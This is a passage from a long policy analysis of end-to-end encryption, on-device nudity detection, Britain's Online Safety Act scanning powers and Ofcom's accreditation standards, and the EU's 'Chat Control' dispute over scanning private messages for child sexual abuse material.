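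Preventing contact between groomers and minors may do more. According to documents from the New Mexico case, a 2019 internal test found that 26% of the people Facebook recommended to groomers were teenagers, and an employee wrote in 2020 that its friend-suggestion feature was responsible for 80% of improper connections between adults and minors. These internal figures weren't audited, but they suggest that Meta was making introductions it could simply stop making. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, on Instagram in September 2024 and on Facebook and Messenger in April 2025. Biedscheid's order requires Meta to keep these accounts in New Mexico, and bars it from recommending minors to adults they aren't connected with or letting those adults message minors.

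| Method | What it finds or prevents | What it misses | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients' reports, checked by franking | Grooming, threats and unwanted pictures | Offenders trading with each other, and children who stay silent | The people in the reported conversation |
| Account and contact patterns | Adults who approach many children | A patient offender with one victim | Every user's contacts, though not their messages |
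| Scanning public and unencrypted material | Known images, and new ones if a classifier runs | Anything sent under encryption | Everyone who uses those parts of the service |
| Limits on contact | Approaches by strangers | Relatives and family friends, and children who give a false age | Users whose age the company has to establish |

Encryption took the scanning method away from Messenger, and none of the others can find copies of known images that two willing people share.

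### Encryption as protection for children and others

End-to-end encryption protects people's messages even if a company employee tries to read them, a hacker breaks into the company's systems or a government demands them. Journalists' sources and dissidents need that protection most, but they may not know in advance that they need it, which is the main argument for making encryption the default. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society, asked Meta to reverse the Instagram decision and encrypt all private messages there automatically.

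Abuse victims have interests on both sides of this argument. *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* (2026) argues that the rollback matters to survivors of domestic violence and their advocates because the platform may now have access to messages that only the sender and recipient could see before. Someone planning to leave a violent partner has good reason to let as few people as possible read the plan.

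Davis applied the same reasoning to teenagers. They send intimate pictures in private messages, and anyone who got hold of those pictures could blackmail them. Encryption protects them from a thief who breaks into Meta's servers, but it does much less to prevent the usual form of the crime, in which the blackmailer is the recipient. In the cases NCMEC describes, the offender often poses as a young woman, persuades a boy to send a picture and demands money, sometimes within hours. Souras told Congress that more than three dozen boys had killed themselves since 2021 after such blackmail.

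Privacy advocates also worry about how courts treat the decision to encrypt. Mike Masnick, quoted in Schneier's *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption*, points out that New Mexico used Meta's encryption of Messenger as key evidence against it. If a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars partly because it made messages private, it has a financial reason to keep them readable. Biedscheid's later decision to leave Facebook's encryption in place weakens this objection somewhat, but companies' lawyers will still have noticed that encryption was used as evidence.

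### The objection to encrypting where strangers meet children

Child protection organisations mostly do not ask for an end to encryption. Souras said NCMEC supports it, but objected to making it the default on social media without adequate safeguards for children. Their argument is that Facebook and Instagram help an adult find a child, and encryption on Messenger then hides what the adult writes. Gonzales called this connection a pipeline. Davis had said much the same in her 2019 email. Meta does not use default encryption on Messenger Kids, the version it built for children. Biedscheid made the same distinction when he left WhatsApp out of his order because it does not recommend people to one another.

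This argument is much better than one against encryption in general, but it supports two remedies. Meta could make the messages readable again, or it could stop introducing adults to children. Stopping the introductions would keep everybody's messages private and would also protect children whose groomers write nothing that software recognises. It would do nothing about abuse images already in circulation, or about children abused by someone they already know, such as an uncle. Davis testified that such people commit a significant share of the exploitation.

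The two sides disagree partly about facts, namely how many of the lost reports would have led police to a child, whether offenders would have moved to another encrypted app, and how far behavioural signals make up for the missing messages. Meta could do much to answer the last question by publishing how many adult accounts it restricted for approaching children before and after it encrypted Messenger, and how many of those restrictions it later reversed. Answering the first would require NCMEC and the police to trace what happened to Messenger reports from 2023.

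Better figures would not settle the whole disagreement. Even if both sides accepted that reading Messenger conversations would lead police to a few hundred more abused children a year, some people would think that more than enough reason to let software check a billion people's conversations. Others would still refuse, because they think private conversation should not depend on how much crime a search would uncover, and because they fear the checks would be extended to other purposes. Children on Messenger have interests on both sides, since they may need somebody to notice an abuser and may also need to write to a friend, a doctor or a helpline without anyone else reading it.

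## Nudity warnings that stay on the device

A classifier on a phone can examine pictures that Meta's servers cannot read, without sending the result anywhere. Apple, Google and Instagram all offer software that looks for nudity of any kind and blurs the picture or warns the phone's user, without reporting to any company or police force. Client-side scanning does report what it finds, so comparing the two helps to show whether the danger lies in the detector or in the reporting.

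### Apple's warnings and the parental alert

Apple announced Communication Safety in August 2021, on the same day as its photo-matching plan, and many people confused the two. The feature was for children's accounts in Apple's Messages app. A classifier on the phone examined each picture a child received or was about to send. If the picture looked sexually explicit, the phone blurred it, explained why and offered the child advice. Parents of children under 13 could choose to get an alert if the child went on to view or send the picture, and the phone would warn the child about the alert first.

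Most of the criticism concerned the alert. In an open letter that month, more than 90 civil society organisations argued that Apple was assuming the adult on the account was a caring parent. They warned that an alert could reveal that a child was gay to parents who would punish them, or give a violent father another way to control his daughter. They also said such classifiers often mistake art and health information for sexual material, so a child could get into trouble over a harmless image.

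There was also a case for alerting parents. An abuser who persuades an 11-year-old to send a picture usually also persuades the child to keep quiet, and a parent is the person most likely to step in. Apple nevertheless dropped the alert when it released the feature in the United States in December 2021, keeping the same classifier but letting the child choose whether to message a trusted adult. This protects children whose parents are dangerous but does little for those who have promised an abuser not to tell anyone.

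Apple later introduced the feature in other countries, extended it to videos, and in 2023 switched it on by default for children under 13. It also gave adults an optional version and let other companies' apps use the same detector. By June 2026 the feature covered Messages, FaceTime and AirDrop, which sends files between nearby devices, according to *Starmer tells Apple and Google to ban nude images on children's phones*.

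### Instagram, Google Messages and SafetyCore

Instagram began testing its nudity protection in April 2024. It blurs nude pictures in direct messages, reminds people who are about to send one that the recipient could forward it, and is on by default for teenagers. The phone analyses the pictures, so the feature also worked in Instagram's encrypted chats, and Meta does not see a picture unless somebody reports it. Meta has since removed that encryption, so only its own policy keeps it from moving the check to its servers.

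Google's version, Sensitive Content Warnings, works much the same way in its Messages app. Adults have to switch it on, but it is on by default for children's accounts. It relies on a separate Android component called SafetyCore, which Google began installing on phones in late 2024 without asking their owners. When people noticed SafetyCore in early 2025, posts spread on social media claiming that Google was now searching everybody's photographs.

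SafetyCore holds classification models that an app can use to check a particular picture, and it returns the result to the app. Google said that SafetyCore examines content only when an app requests it, through a feature that the user can switch off. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, are often critical of Google, but they agreed that SafetyCore reported nothing to Google or anyone else. They objected that neither the software nor its models were open source, so outsiders could not easily check them. Google had also installed SafetyCore on people's phones without telling them, which was a poor way to introduce software whose appeal depends on trust.

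### Errors, and whether anyone heeds the warnings

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next, and here it is much less than it was for Mark in San Francisco. The model that researchers built for the Polish hotline wrongly flagged about 0.8% of ordinary photographs. Commercial classifiers may be far better, but if a phone's classifier had the same error rate, a teenager who took 20 ordinary photographs a day would have one flagged by mistake about every six days. The teenager could tap past a warning, but would lose the photograph if the phone blocked it. If the phone sent every flag to a company, ten million such teenagers would generate 1.6 million false reports a day.

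Meta reported in July 2025 that 99% of people had left nudity protection on and that more than 40% of the blurred pictures received in June had stayed blurred. It also reported that people who saw a warning before forwarding a suspected nude picture decided against it about 45% of the time. This suggests that warnings have some effect, but Meta did not separate teenagers from adults or say how many people would have changed their minds without a warning.

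A warning probably works best when a child is acting on impulse or receives a picture they did not expect. It is much weaker against a blackmailer or groomer, who can tell the child to tap through it. This is the main argument for blocking the picture instead.

### Britain's plan to block nude images

British ministers have adopted that argument. In December 2025 they promised in *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy* that no child in Britain would be able to use a phone to take, send or look at a nude picture (VAWG stands for violence against women and girls). But the strategy itself did not require companies to make this happen. Figueiredo (2025), in *UK strategy avoids urging tech firms to add device-level nudity-blocking tools*, noted that the government said only that it was "working constructively with companies". The Children's Commissioner for England wanted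 the government to require nudity detection on every device a child owns, and named a commercial product, HarmBlock, as the technology to use.

Six months later the government gave Apple and Google three months to act. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* called for blocking across the whole device, on old phones as well as new ones, which went well beyond Communication Safety. Apple had recently introduced age checks for British iPhone users and switched on its safety features for anyone it had not verified as over 18. But its nudity detection did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps, so a child could still take a nude picture and send it elsewhere. The government threatened fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives. A minister told the House of Lords that a parent handing down a phone would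 only have to reset it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

On 8 September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that both companies had made significant commitments, including to block nude images and not just blur them, but that these did not match the scale of the crisis. She promised primary legislation. The next day the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) gave three principles for the law:

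- Phones must block nude images for under-18s across every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filter must be on by default, without any action by parents.
- The only way for anyone to take, view or send a nude image should be to prove that they are an adult.

None of this is law yet. *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* gave no date for a bill beyond "as soon as we can", and said the government would reconsider whether it needed one if the companies solved the problem themselves. For now Apple and Google are changing their software voluntarily, under the threat of a law that nobody outside government has seen in detail. In October MPs asked both companies to hurry, according to *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026) by the NSPCC, a British children's charity.

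### The arguments over blocking

Supporters' best argument is that a camera that blocks nudity can prevent a picture from being taken at all. Hash matching finds a picture after it has begun to circulate, and a classifier on a server finds it after the child has sent it. In *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’*, the Internet Watch Foundation expects an instant reduction in new abuse material, much of which children make of themselves because somebody has groomed, tricked or pressured them. The foundation's service for removing such pictures received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Barnardo's, another charity, found that about one in seven girls aged 13 to 15 had been asked for a nude picture. The campaigner Roxy Longworth hopes that blocking will spare other children the pressure and shame she felt as a teenager.

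Nandy told Parliament that children had generated 91% of "these images" themselves, in a passage that the official record, Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), marks as corrected. The government's announcements give 91% as the share of online child sexual abuse reports in 2024 that contained self-generated material. A report can cover a page with many pictures, only one of which a child took, so the share of images could be much lower. The figure still suggests that blocking on children's phones would reach a large part of the problem, but it would not stop an adult from using their own phone to film a child.

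The National Crime Agency also supports the plan, but says that restricting the features offenders use to reach children on online platforms is still an important part of reducing harm. That is sensible, because a groomer can still arrange to meet a child whose camera is blocked.

The government also claims more for the technology than its evidence supports. It points to HarmBlock, made by the British company SafeToNet, as proof that blocking is achievable. SafeToNet's chairman, Richard Pursey, calls it proven and says that no data enters or leaves the application. The government's announcement repeats these claims but gives no rate of false alarms or missed pictures. In *The evangelicals who want to control kids' mobile phones*, Muir discusses the founders' religious views and their past links to Prince Andrew, which have no bearing on whether the product works. He more usefully questions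 whether anyone could install it on tens of millions of devices in three months.

ISPreview, a website about British internet services, raises practical difficulties. People can set up a phone offline, and someone replacing a stolen phone may have no identity document or payment card to hand. A filter might also mistake a harmless picture, such as a close-up of a peach, for nudity. The photographs that got Mark into trouble suggest a more serious problem. Under the September principles, a 16-year-old could not photograph a rash for a doctor, because the rule has no exception for medical pictures and the software could not recognise them anyway.

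Ramokapane and colleagues object to device restrictions in general, which they group with age bans and monitoring as ways of containing children. They warn that such measures can push children into less visible places online and damage their trust in adults. This is plausible for a teenager determined to send a picture, who could borrow an older friend's phone and would then be less likely to ask for help, but it is less persuasive for a ten-year-old.

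### Extending the block to adults' phones

In November 2026 Jess Phillips, a former safeguarding minister, called for every phone, tablet and laptop sold in Britain to block CSAM, including in live streams, whoever owns the device. She was supported by Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister who had proposed a similar requirement in March, in an amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). On 1 December Nandy said that the government was considering the idea, which about 50 Labour MPs had reportedly also called for (Lynch, 2026, *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*).

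This extension would give the software a much harder job. On a child's phone the classifier only has to recognise nudity, because the account shows the user's age. An adult may lawfully look at pictures of naked adults, so a filter on an adult's phone also has to judge the age of the person in the picture. In the test on captioned web pictures, even the best method that used only the image got about one picture in nine wrong. A blocker would need to do far better, and its most common hard case would be a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath.

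In News Made Clear's *Jess Phillips calls for devices to block child sexual abuse images* (2026), John Tanagho of International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organisation, argues that the software could work without sending reports anywhere or weakening encryption. He accepts that it would not catch everything. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch opposes the software in *Former minister calls for device-level spyware on Britons' phones* (2026). Its head of advocacy, Jack Coulson, expects the filters to censor innocent family photographs and fears that companies will use private pictures to train AI. He would focus on policing instead, since eight in ten people convicted of possessing abuse images avoid prison.

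He is right that blocking does nothing to bring abusers to justice. The phone protects everyone's privacy by reporting nothing, so the police don't find out about a man whose phone has just blocked 300 abuse images.

### From a warning to surveillance

Coulson also fears that the technology could later be used for wider surveillance. The detector itself does not prevent this, since anyone who can retrain it could make phones blur protest banners. The present warnings have no way to send the result to anyone else, but four changes would create one or make it easier to add.

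| Change | How far it has gone | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| A setting the user cannot switch off | Promised in Britain for everyone who has not proved they are an adult | The government, not the owner, decides that the phone checks pictures |
| An age or identity check | Already in use on British iPhones | Possibly a record tying a named person to the phone, depending on the method |
| A new category | Under consideration in Britain, for CSAM on adults' phones | A search for something illegal instead of something the user may not want to see |
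| A message sent out | Apple dropped its parental alert, and in late 2024 began testing a way for children in Australia to report nude pictures to it | Someone else learns what is on the phone |

Only the last change turns a warning into surveillance. The Australian feature is not surveillance, because the child decides whether to send the report, as the recipient does with message franking. Apple or Google could remove that choice by making reports automatic in a software update once the classifier was running in every app.

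Unlike a silent scanner, these warnings show the user every flag, which makes misuse easier to spot. If a phone started blurring political leaflets, its user would notice within hours. Researchers could also monitor what data the phone sent, though silent reports on a few chosen people would be harder to detect.

Compulsory blocking can do harm even if phones report nothing. If a government made every phone block a banned photograph, it would suppress the photograph without learning who had tried to open it. So the first and third changes matter even if the fourth never happens. The government said in June that companies must not threaten privacy or collect any data. A statute could turn that into a ban on sending any result off the device, and limit the filter to nudity. A later Parliament could remove either limit, and Phillips's proposal would already replace the second, two months after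 ministers promised the law. That would put a compulsory filter on the phones of adults who had proved their age, though it would not be function creep, because the purpose would still be to protect children.

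## The United Kingdom's power to require scanning technology

Britain does not yet have a law for blocking nude images on phones, but section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a company to use software to scan what its users send, including in private. The same power in the hands of an American regulator would put prosecutions at risk under the Fourth Amendment. Britain has no equivalent rule, so the limits on Ofcom's power come from conditions in the Act and from human rights law.

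### What Ofcom can order

Ofcom calls such an order a Technology Notice. One kind requires a company to use a specific tool, accredited by Ofcom as meeting published standards of accuracy, to find illegal content and either take it down quickly or stop people from seeing it. The other requires the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a suitable tool, which would suit a case where none is ready.

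Ofcom's statement of 8 May, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), sets out what a notice can cover. Notices mainly target child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), a legal category wider than CSAM. CSEA includes images, links to abuse material, manuals for abusers and attempts to arrange sexual activity with a child, so a notice could require software that analyses text.

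A company that receives a notice to use a tool must also make any changes to its service that the tool needs to work effectively. According to the Act's explanatory notes, these changes must be proportionate. To comply, a company with an encrypted service would have to build a scanner into its app or give up the encryption.

An order to use a tool can last for up to three years, and it applies only to the service as it operates in the UK or affects UK users. The company may let the software act alone or add human moderators, and Ofcom may require it to let users challenge removals. A separate section requires companies to report CSEA to the National Crime Agency, so a match could lead to a police investigation as well as removal of the image.

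### The steps before a notice

Ofcom cannot order a company to use a tool until several things have happened:

1. The Secretary of State publishes minimum standards of accuracy, on Ofcom's advice.
2. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits the tool against those standards.
3. Ofcom obtains a report on the company's case from a "skilled person", an outside expert it chooses.
4. Ofcom sends the company a warning notice and considers its reply.
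5. Ofcom decides that the order is necessary and proportionate.

When making that decision, Ofcom must weigh how much illegal content the service carries, how severe the harm is and what the company already does about it. It must also consider free expression, privacy law, the protection of journalists' sources, and whether a less intrusive measure would significantly reduce the material. That last question could well decide a case about a service like Messenger, where limits on contact between adults and children might reduce grooming enough to make scanning for it unnecessary.

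Ofcom has also promised to consider whether a notice is technically feasible for the company, though the Act does not require it to do so. Ofcom must take its own guidance into account, but it can revise that guidance. No judge has to approve a notice in advance, though a company can appeal against a notice.

### Private messages, and a second category

Ofcom's codes of practice describe how companies can meet their general safety duties, but they may not recommend software that analyses private content or the data about it. An order under section 121 can require companies to scan private messages, but only for CSEA. An order about terrorism can cover only content that users communicate publicly. To decide what is public, Ofcom considers how many people in Britain can see the content, what restricts access to it and how easily others can forward it. A channel with thousands of members would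 presumably count as public even if it looked like a chat.

The difference makes sense because context matters much more when judging a clip of an attack than an abuse image. Ofcom agrees that recognising terrorism content can require nuanced judgement about context, and a scanner checking a single private message would have very little context.

Section 121 has covered both terrorism and CSEA content from the start. Parliament named both openly, so this isn't function creep in the strict sense, but it would be inaccurate to defend the section as a power that exists only to protect children. Only a legal limit keeps terrorism scanning out of private messages. Once a messaging company had installed a scanner to comply with a CSEA notice, a later Parliament could extend the search by amending a few words.

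Ofcom has a mixed record on extending automated detection beyond CSAM. It dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). But its priorities for 2026 included a standard on hash matching to stop people uploading known intimate images without consent, according to *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

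### How a tool is scored

The Secretary of State published the standards on 4 September 2026 as the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The pass marks and formula below are those that Ofcom drafted in May, which the Secretary of State was free to change.

Accreditation is an audit of evidence that the developer supplies. The developer answers a set of questions about the tool, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and nothing if it is missing or appears misleading. The questions belong to 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The score for an objective or a principle is the share of the available points that the developer earned:

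$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{points earned}}{5\times\text{number of questions}}$$

The overall score is a weighted average of the four principles' scores:

$$\text{overall}=0.3\,T+0.3\,F+0.3\,R+0.1\,M$$

To pass, a tool must score at least 60 overall, at least 60 for each principle, at least 80 for the performance metrics objective, and at least 40 for every other objective.

Ofcom will set the questions, so this invented example assumes five for each objective. For performance metrics, the developer gives four strong answers and one with limitations, which earns 21 points out of 25, or 84 out of 100. The developer's weakest objectives each score 48, with two strong answers, two limited ones and one blank.

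| Principle | Points earned | Score | Weight | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 62 of 100 | 62 | 0.3 | 18.6 |
| Fairness | 45 of 75 | 60 | 0.3 | 18.0 |
| Robustness | 80 of 125 | 64 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Maintainability | 80 of 100 | 80 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| Overall | | | | 63.8 |

The tool passes, but if one more of its answers on performance metrics had been limited, that objective would have scored 68 and the tool would have failed, regardless of its scores on the other objectives.

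The overall score does not affect which tools pass. It is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so a tool that scores at least 60 on each principle also scores at least 60 overall, whatever the weights.

A developer can meet the other pass marks with weak evidence. On an objective with five questions, a developer can score 40 with two strong answers and three blanks. That would be enough for the objective on deliberate attacks, such as the altered pictures that fooled Apple's NeuralHash, if the developer made up the points elsewhere under robustness. Even on performance metrics, four strong answers and one blank can earn a score of 80.

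A developer may also persuade the assessor to exclude the objectives on human validation, bias and data processing if it never had access to the training data or to the tool's inputs and outputs, as can happen with illegal images. The fairness score would then depend on a single objective, whether Ofcom and the companies using the tool can understand its decisions.

### No limit on false alarms

Developers must measure and report their tool's false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. A tool that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in a thousand could pass if its developer had tested it thoroughly, even though on most services nearly all the pictures it flagged would be innocent.

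Ofcom wanted one set of principles to cover very different tools, from hash matching to text analysis, and both terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It says it will reconsider the false positive rate before it issues a notice, and may then commission independent tests of whether the tool suits the service. This is partly reasonable, because the same rate produces different workloads on different services. But Ofcom could have set a maximum false positive rate for each type of tool, or a minimum precision at a stated prevalence.

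The National Crime Agency suggested something close to the second option when it told Ofcom that test data should contain an explicit ratio of illegal to innocent items. Ofcom declined to fix a ratio, and its draft lets developers choose their own test data and show that the data are good enough.

### No independent tests

In its *Technology Notices consultation* (2024), Ofcom was still considering a second stage, in which it or another assessor would run every tool of the same type on the same data. It abandoned that stage in May 2026. Independent tests would have cost both Ofcom and the developers money, and might have deterred developers from applying. Applying is voluntary, and if no tool passes, Ofcom can't order anyone to use one. It therefore advised the government to set standards no higher than necessary.

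Ofcom itself gave the best argument against that decision. It said it would not make developers use a particular dataset because there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the tests honestly. The same is true of tests on data that developers pick themselves, and an independent test would largely solve the problem.

Such an audit would probably also pass the networks in which Jain and colleagues hid face recognition, because those networks performed as well at matching images as networks without it. One of the draft's objectives is to protect the algorithm's integrity during development, but the developer, who in this case is the attacker, would supply the evidence that this objective had been met.

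The National Crime Agency wanted more testing than Ofcom adopted. Besides the fixed ratio, it said that running every tool on the same data, including real abuse images, could help build trust, and that independent tests should cover wholly and partly synthetic images. It also asked who could lawfully supply and store this data. The Internet Watch Foundation is one candidate because, according to its *IWF response to Technology Notices consultation*, an agreement with police chiefs and prosecutors gives its analysts immunity from prosecution. But it also supplies hash lists to the industry, so someone else would have to judge the results.

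Child protection charities worried more about the burden on developers. The foundation and the NSPCC both warned Ofcom about cost and complexity. They wanted accreditation to become a respected certificate that would encourage developers to apply, and the foundation compared it to the Kitemark, a British safety symbol. Ofcom refused because accreditation only means that it could consider a tool for a notice, not that it endorses the tool. The charities' concern is reasonable, since the scheme can't protect children if no developers apply. But a certificate that the public trusted would need independent tests, which the scheme lacks.

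The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, calls accreditation "a crucial safeguard for privacy". If so, weaknesses in accreditation affect people who send messages at least as much as they affect developers.

### Encryption comes last

Ofcom will consider a tool's effect on encryption when it is considering a notice to a particular company, not when it accredits the tool. X told Ofcom that software cannot look for specific content on an encrypted service without compromising the encryption, and that accrediting tools for such services was therefore inappropriate. Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of abuse, said that the scheme had too few safeguards against new security risks and could endanger people's access to encrypted services.

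Ofcom replied that Parliament had not limited the types of technology it could accredit, and that it could not judge the effect on people's rights until it knew the service, the content and the tool. This is a good answer for PhotoDNA, which can run almost anywhere, but a poor one for a scanner built only to run inside encrypted apps, because the application for accreditation would show Ofcom how companies were going to use the scanner.

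Ministers' intentions are also disputed. Three academics, Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn, asked Ofcom to state that a notice would never require a company to remove or weaken end-to-end encryption. They said this would make explicit what Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, was understood to have meant. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, told Ofcom that notices could not be issued against encrypted services, citing a July 2023 statement by Parkinson. The Act contains no exemption for encrypted services. Big Brother Watch and other groups had supported amendments to exclude private messaging from the power, but Parliament did not adopt them.

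### Can a scanner for encrypted messages be safe?

Levy and Robinson's 2022 paper is the most detailed argument that client-side scanning can work safely. They found no reason why it could not do so in many situations, though they thought it needed more research. They reached this view by considering each kind of abuse separately, since each calls for a different tool with different risks. For known images they proposed a jointly audited list, but for grooming they proposed only a model that advises the child.

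Levy and Robinson's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the flaws of Apple's design as flaws of every possible design. It gives much less support to section 121, because none of the 16 objectives requires the safeguards on which their argument depends. A matching tool could be accredited without a jointly approved list or any proof that every user is checked against the same one. Ofcom says it could specify the database in a notice. A state regulator would then choose the list, a job that Levy and Robinson gave to child protection organisations in many countries.

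The government had also funded prototypes through its Safety Tech Challenge Fund, which supported five projects from 2021 to detect abuse material in encrypted services. University researchers at REPHRAIN evaluated them. One project, led by SafeToNet, aimed to stop devices from filming pornography and violence as well as child abuse.

The evaluators concluded that nobody could guarantee the confidentiality of encrypted messages if software monitored everything before encryption. Awais Rashid, the Bristol professor who directed REPHRAIN, said in July 2023 that the tools had no built-in safeguards to stop people from repurposing them to monitor other communications, and that they gave users no way to contest a decision. The tools were small, early prototypes, so these gaps show only that they were not ready. The confidentiality problem is harder to fix, because it applies to any scanner that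 checks every message, however accurate.

Levy and Robinson's approach suggests in reply that a check revealing nothing unless it finds a match leaves innocent messages as private as before. Much of the technical dispute is about when privacy is lost. People who think it is lost only when someone learns what a message contains can accept a very accurate scanner with a trustworthy list, but those who think it is lost as soon as software works for someone else inside the conversation can't accept any scanner, however accurate.

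Ofcom says its standards closely match REPHRAIN's criteria on performance, fairness and maintainability. The standards omit REPHRAIN's formal human rights assessment, which Ofcom leaves until it considers issuing a notice. None of Ofcom's objectives covers an operator giving an accredited tool a new target.

### The human rights argument

The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public body such as Ofcom to breach the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the convention protects private life and correspondence, and Article 10 protects free expression. Governments may restrict both for purposes such as preventing crime, but only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

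*Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025), by the free expression group Index on Censorship, argues that notices are "fundamentally incompatible" with these rights because they would end access to encrypted messaging in Britain. A company that could not comply without weakening its encryption everywhere might withdraw the service, as Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new British customers in 2025. Millions of people who had done nothing wrong would then lose their protection because of what a small number had sent.

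The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) supports this argument. The case concerned an order for the messaging service Telegram to help the Russian security service decrypt suspects' messages. Telegram said it could not do this without weakening encryption for everybody. The court held that such a requirement was disproportionate and breached Article 8. British courts must take the judgment into account.

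Ofcom's lawyers would presumably reply that a scanner in an app decrypts nothing and that the Russian law had very few safeguards. They could also cite *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), where the same court found that Finland had breached a 12-year-old boy's Article 8 rights. Somebody had posted a sexual advertisement in the boy's name, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the person. Article 8 can therefore require a government to act against abuse online as well as limit how it does so. Ofcom similarly counts children's right to protection from abuse among the interests it has to weigh.

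Index on Censorship's claim is too broad. A notice telling a public image-sharing site to match uploads against a hash list would not end anyone's access to encrypted messages, and many large sites already do this voluntarily. The argument is much stronger against a notice that covered private messages on an encrypted service, especially if the company had shown that it could not comply without exposing every user. A court could quash that notice without ruling on the rest of the power.

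Another legal opinion from the same campaign supports the argument only indirectly. In *The Designation of End-to-End Encryption as a Risk Factor*, Kaufmann and Wills (2024) advised on whether Ofcom could lawfully treat encryption as a danger that companies must include in their risk assessments. They were not asked whether Ofcom could order scanning.

### No notice so far

Ofcom has not used the power. Its report on 2025 confirmed that it had issued no notices and could not yet do so because the standards were unfinished, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026). Martin reports that the standards came into force in September 2026, but that by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool, so it could not have ordered a company to use one. The order Ofcom could issue soonest is one to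 develop a tool, because that requires published standards but no accredited product.

The wait may be long. Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit such tools, and in May it had not decided whether to do the work itself or appoint someone else. It also acknowledged that suitable technology may not exist yet.

In the meantime, Ofcom is regulating what it can without section 121. On 16 November it said it had no power under the Act to regulate devices, which disappointed campaigners who wanted phones to scan for abuse images. That statement does not rule out a scanner inside a messaging app, since the app is part of a service that Ofcom regulates. Martin notes that Ofcom left client-side scanning to section 121.

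Ofcom's new rules require large platforms to look for known and new CSAM, but only in what users share publicly. For encrypted chats, a platform may judge a group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms supported by a British police report. Ofcom accepts that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy", since a decision about the group could affect a member who never shared anything illegal.

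Platforms must also permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted pictures. To avoid a ban, a parent in Mark's position would need the platform to recognise its mistake first. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

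## The European Union's dispute over scanning private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a power similar to Ofcom's, which would let authorities order a messaging company to search its users' messages for known abuse material, new abuse material and grooming. Four and a half years later the EU has not adopted this power, and national governments have stopped asking for it. A temporary EU law lets companies search unencrypted messages if they choose to. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December 2026 to try to agree on permanent rules.

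Opponents call both laws "Chat Control", but the temporary law has only ever allowed companies to scan messages, while the Commission wrote the permanent one to compel them to do so.

### A permission with an expiry date

Companies need permission to scan because European law protects the confidentiality of messages. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids anyone else to intercept or monitor users' communications without their consent. For years it did not apply to messaging apps, which could scan as long as they respected general data protection law. A telecoms reform brought the apps under the directive in December 2020, and scanning for abuse images lost its legal basis, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note to national ambassadors dated 22 June.

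The interim regulation restored the legal cover for scanning from August 2021. It suspends the confidentiality rules only to find, report and remove online child sexual abuse. It applies to messaging apps and webmail but not to SMS or ordinary phone calls. Companies that rely on it must still justify their scanning under data protection law. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, published on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan on this basis.

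The regulation was meant to apply only until the permanent law was in place. Legislators had already extended it once, in 2024, to 3 April 2026.

The permanent law would also create an EU Centre, an agency that would do much of what NCMEC does in the United States. It would receive companies' reports, discard the "manifestly unfounded" ones and pass the rest to the police. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have provisionally agreed on almost everything about the Centre but have been unable to agree on scanning.

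### The orders the Commission wanted

The Commission called its instrument a detection order. Under the 2022 proposal it would have worked like this:

1. A company assesses how likely it is that people will use its service for child sexual abuse, and takes steps to reduce the risk.
2. If a national authority finds that a significant risk remains, it drafts an order. The company can comment and has to explain how it would comply, and the data protection authority gives its opinion.
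3. A court or an independent administrative authority decides whether to issue the order. It has to weigh the benefit against the harm to users' rights.
4. The company searches its service with hashes and other indicators from the EU Centre, for up to two years for images and up to one year for grooming.
5. It reports what it finds to the Centre.

The proposal had one safeguard that the British power lacks, since an order could have required advance approval from somebody independent of the regulator. But the order would have covered everyone who used a service, or part of one, even if nobody suspected them of anything. The proposal also left the choice of technology to the company and did not exempt encrypted services, so a service like WhatsApp could have complied only by scanning on its users' devices or giving up its encryption.

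### Why the Parliament wants orders and the governments do not

The Parliament and the Council both rejected this, but they threw out different parts.

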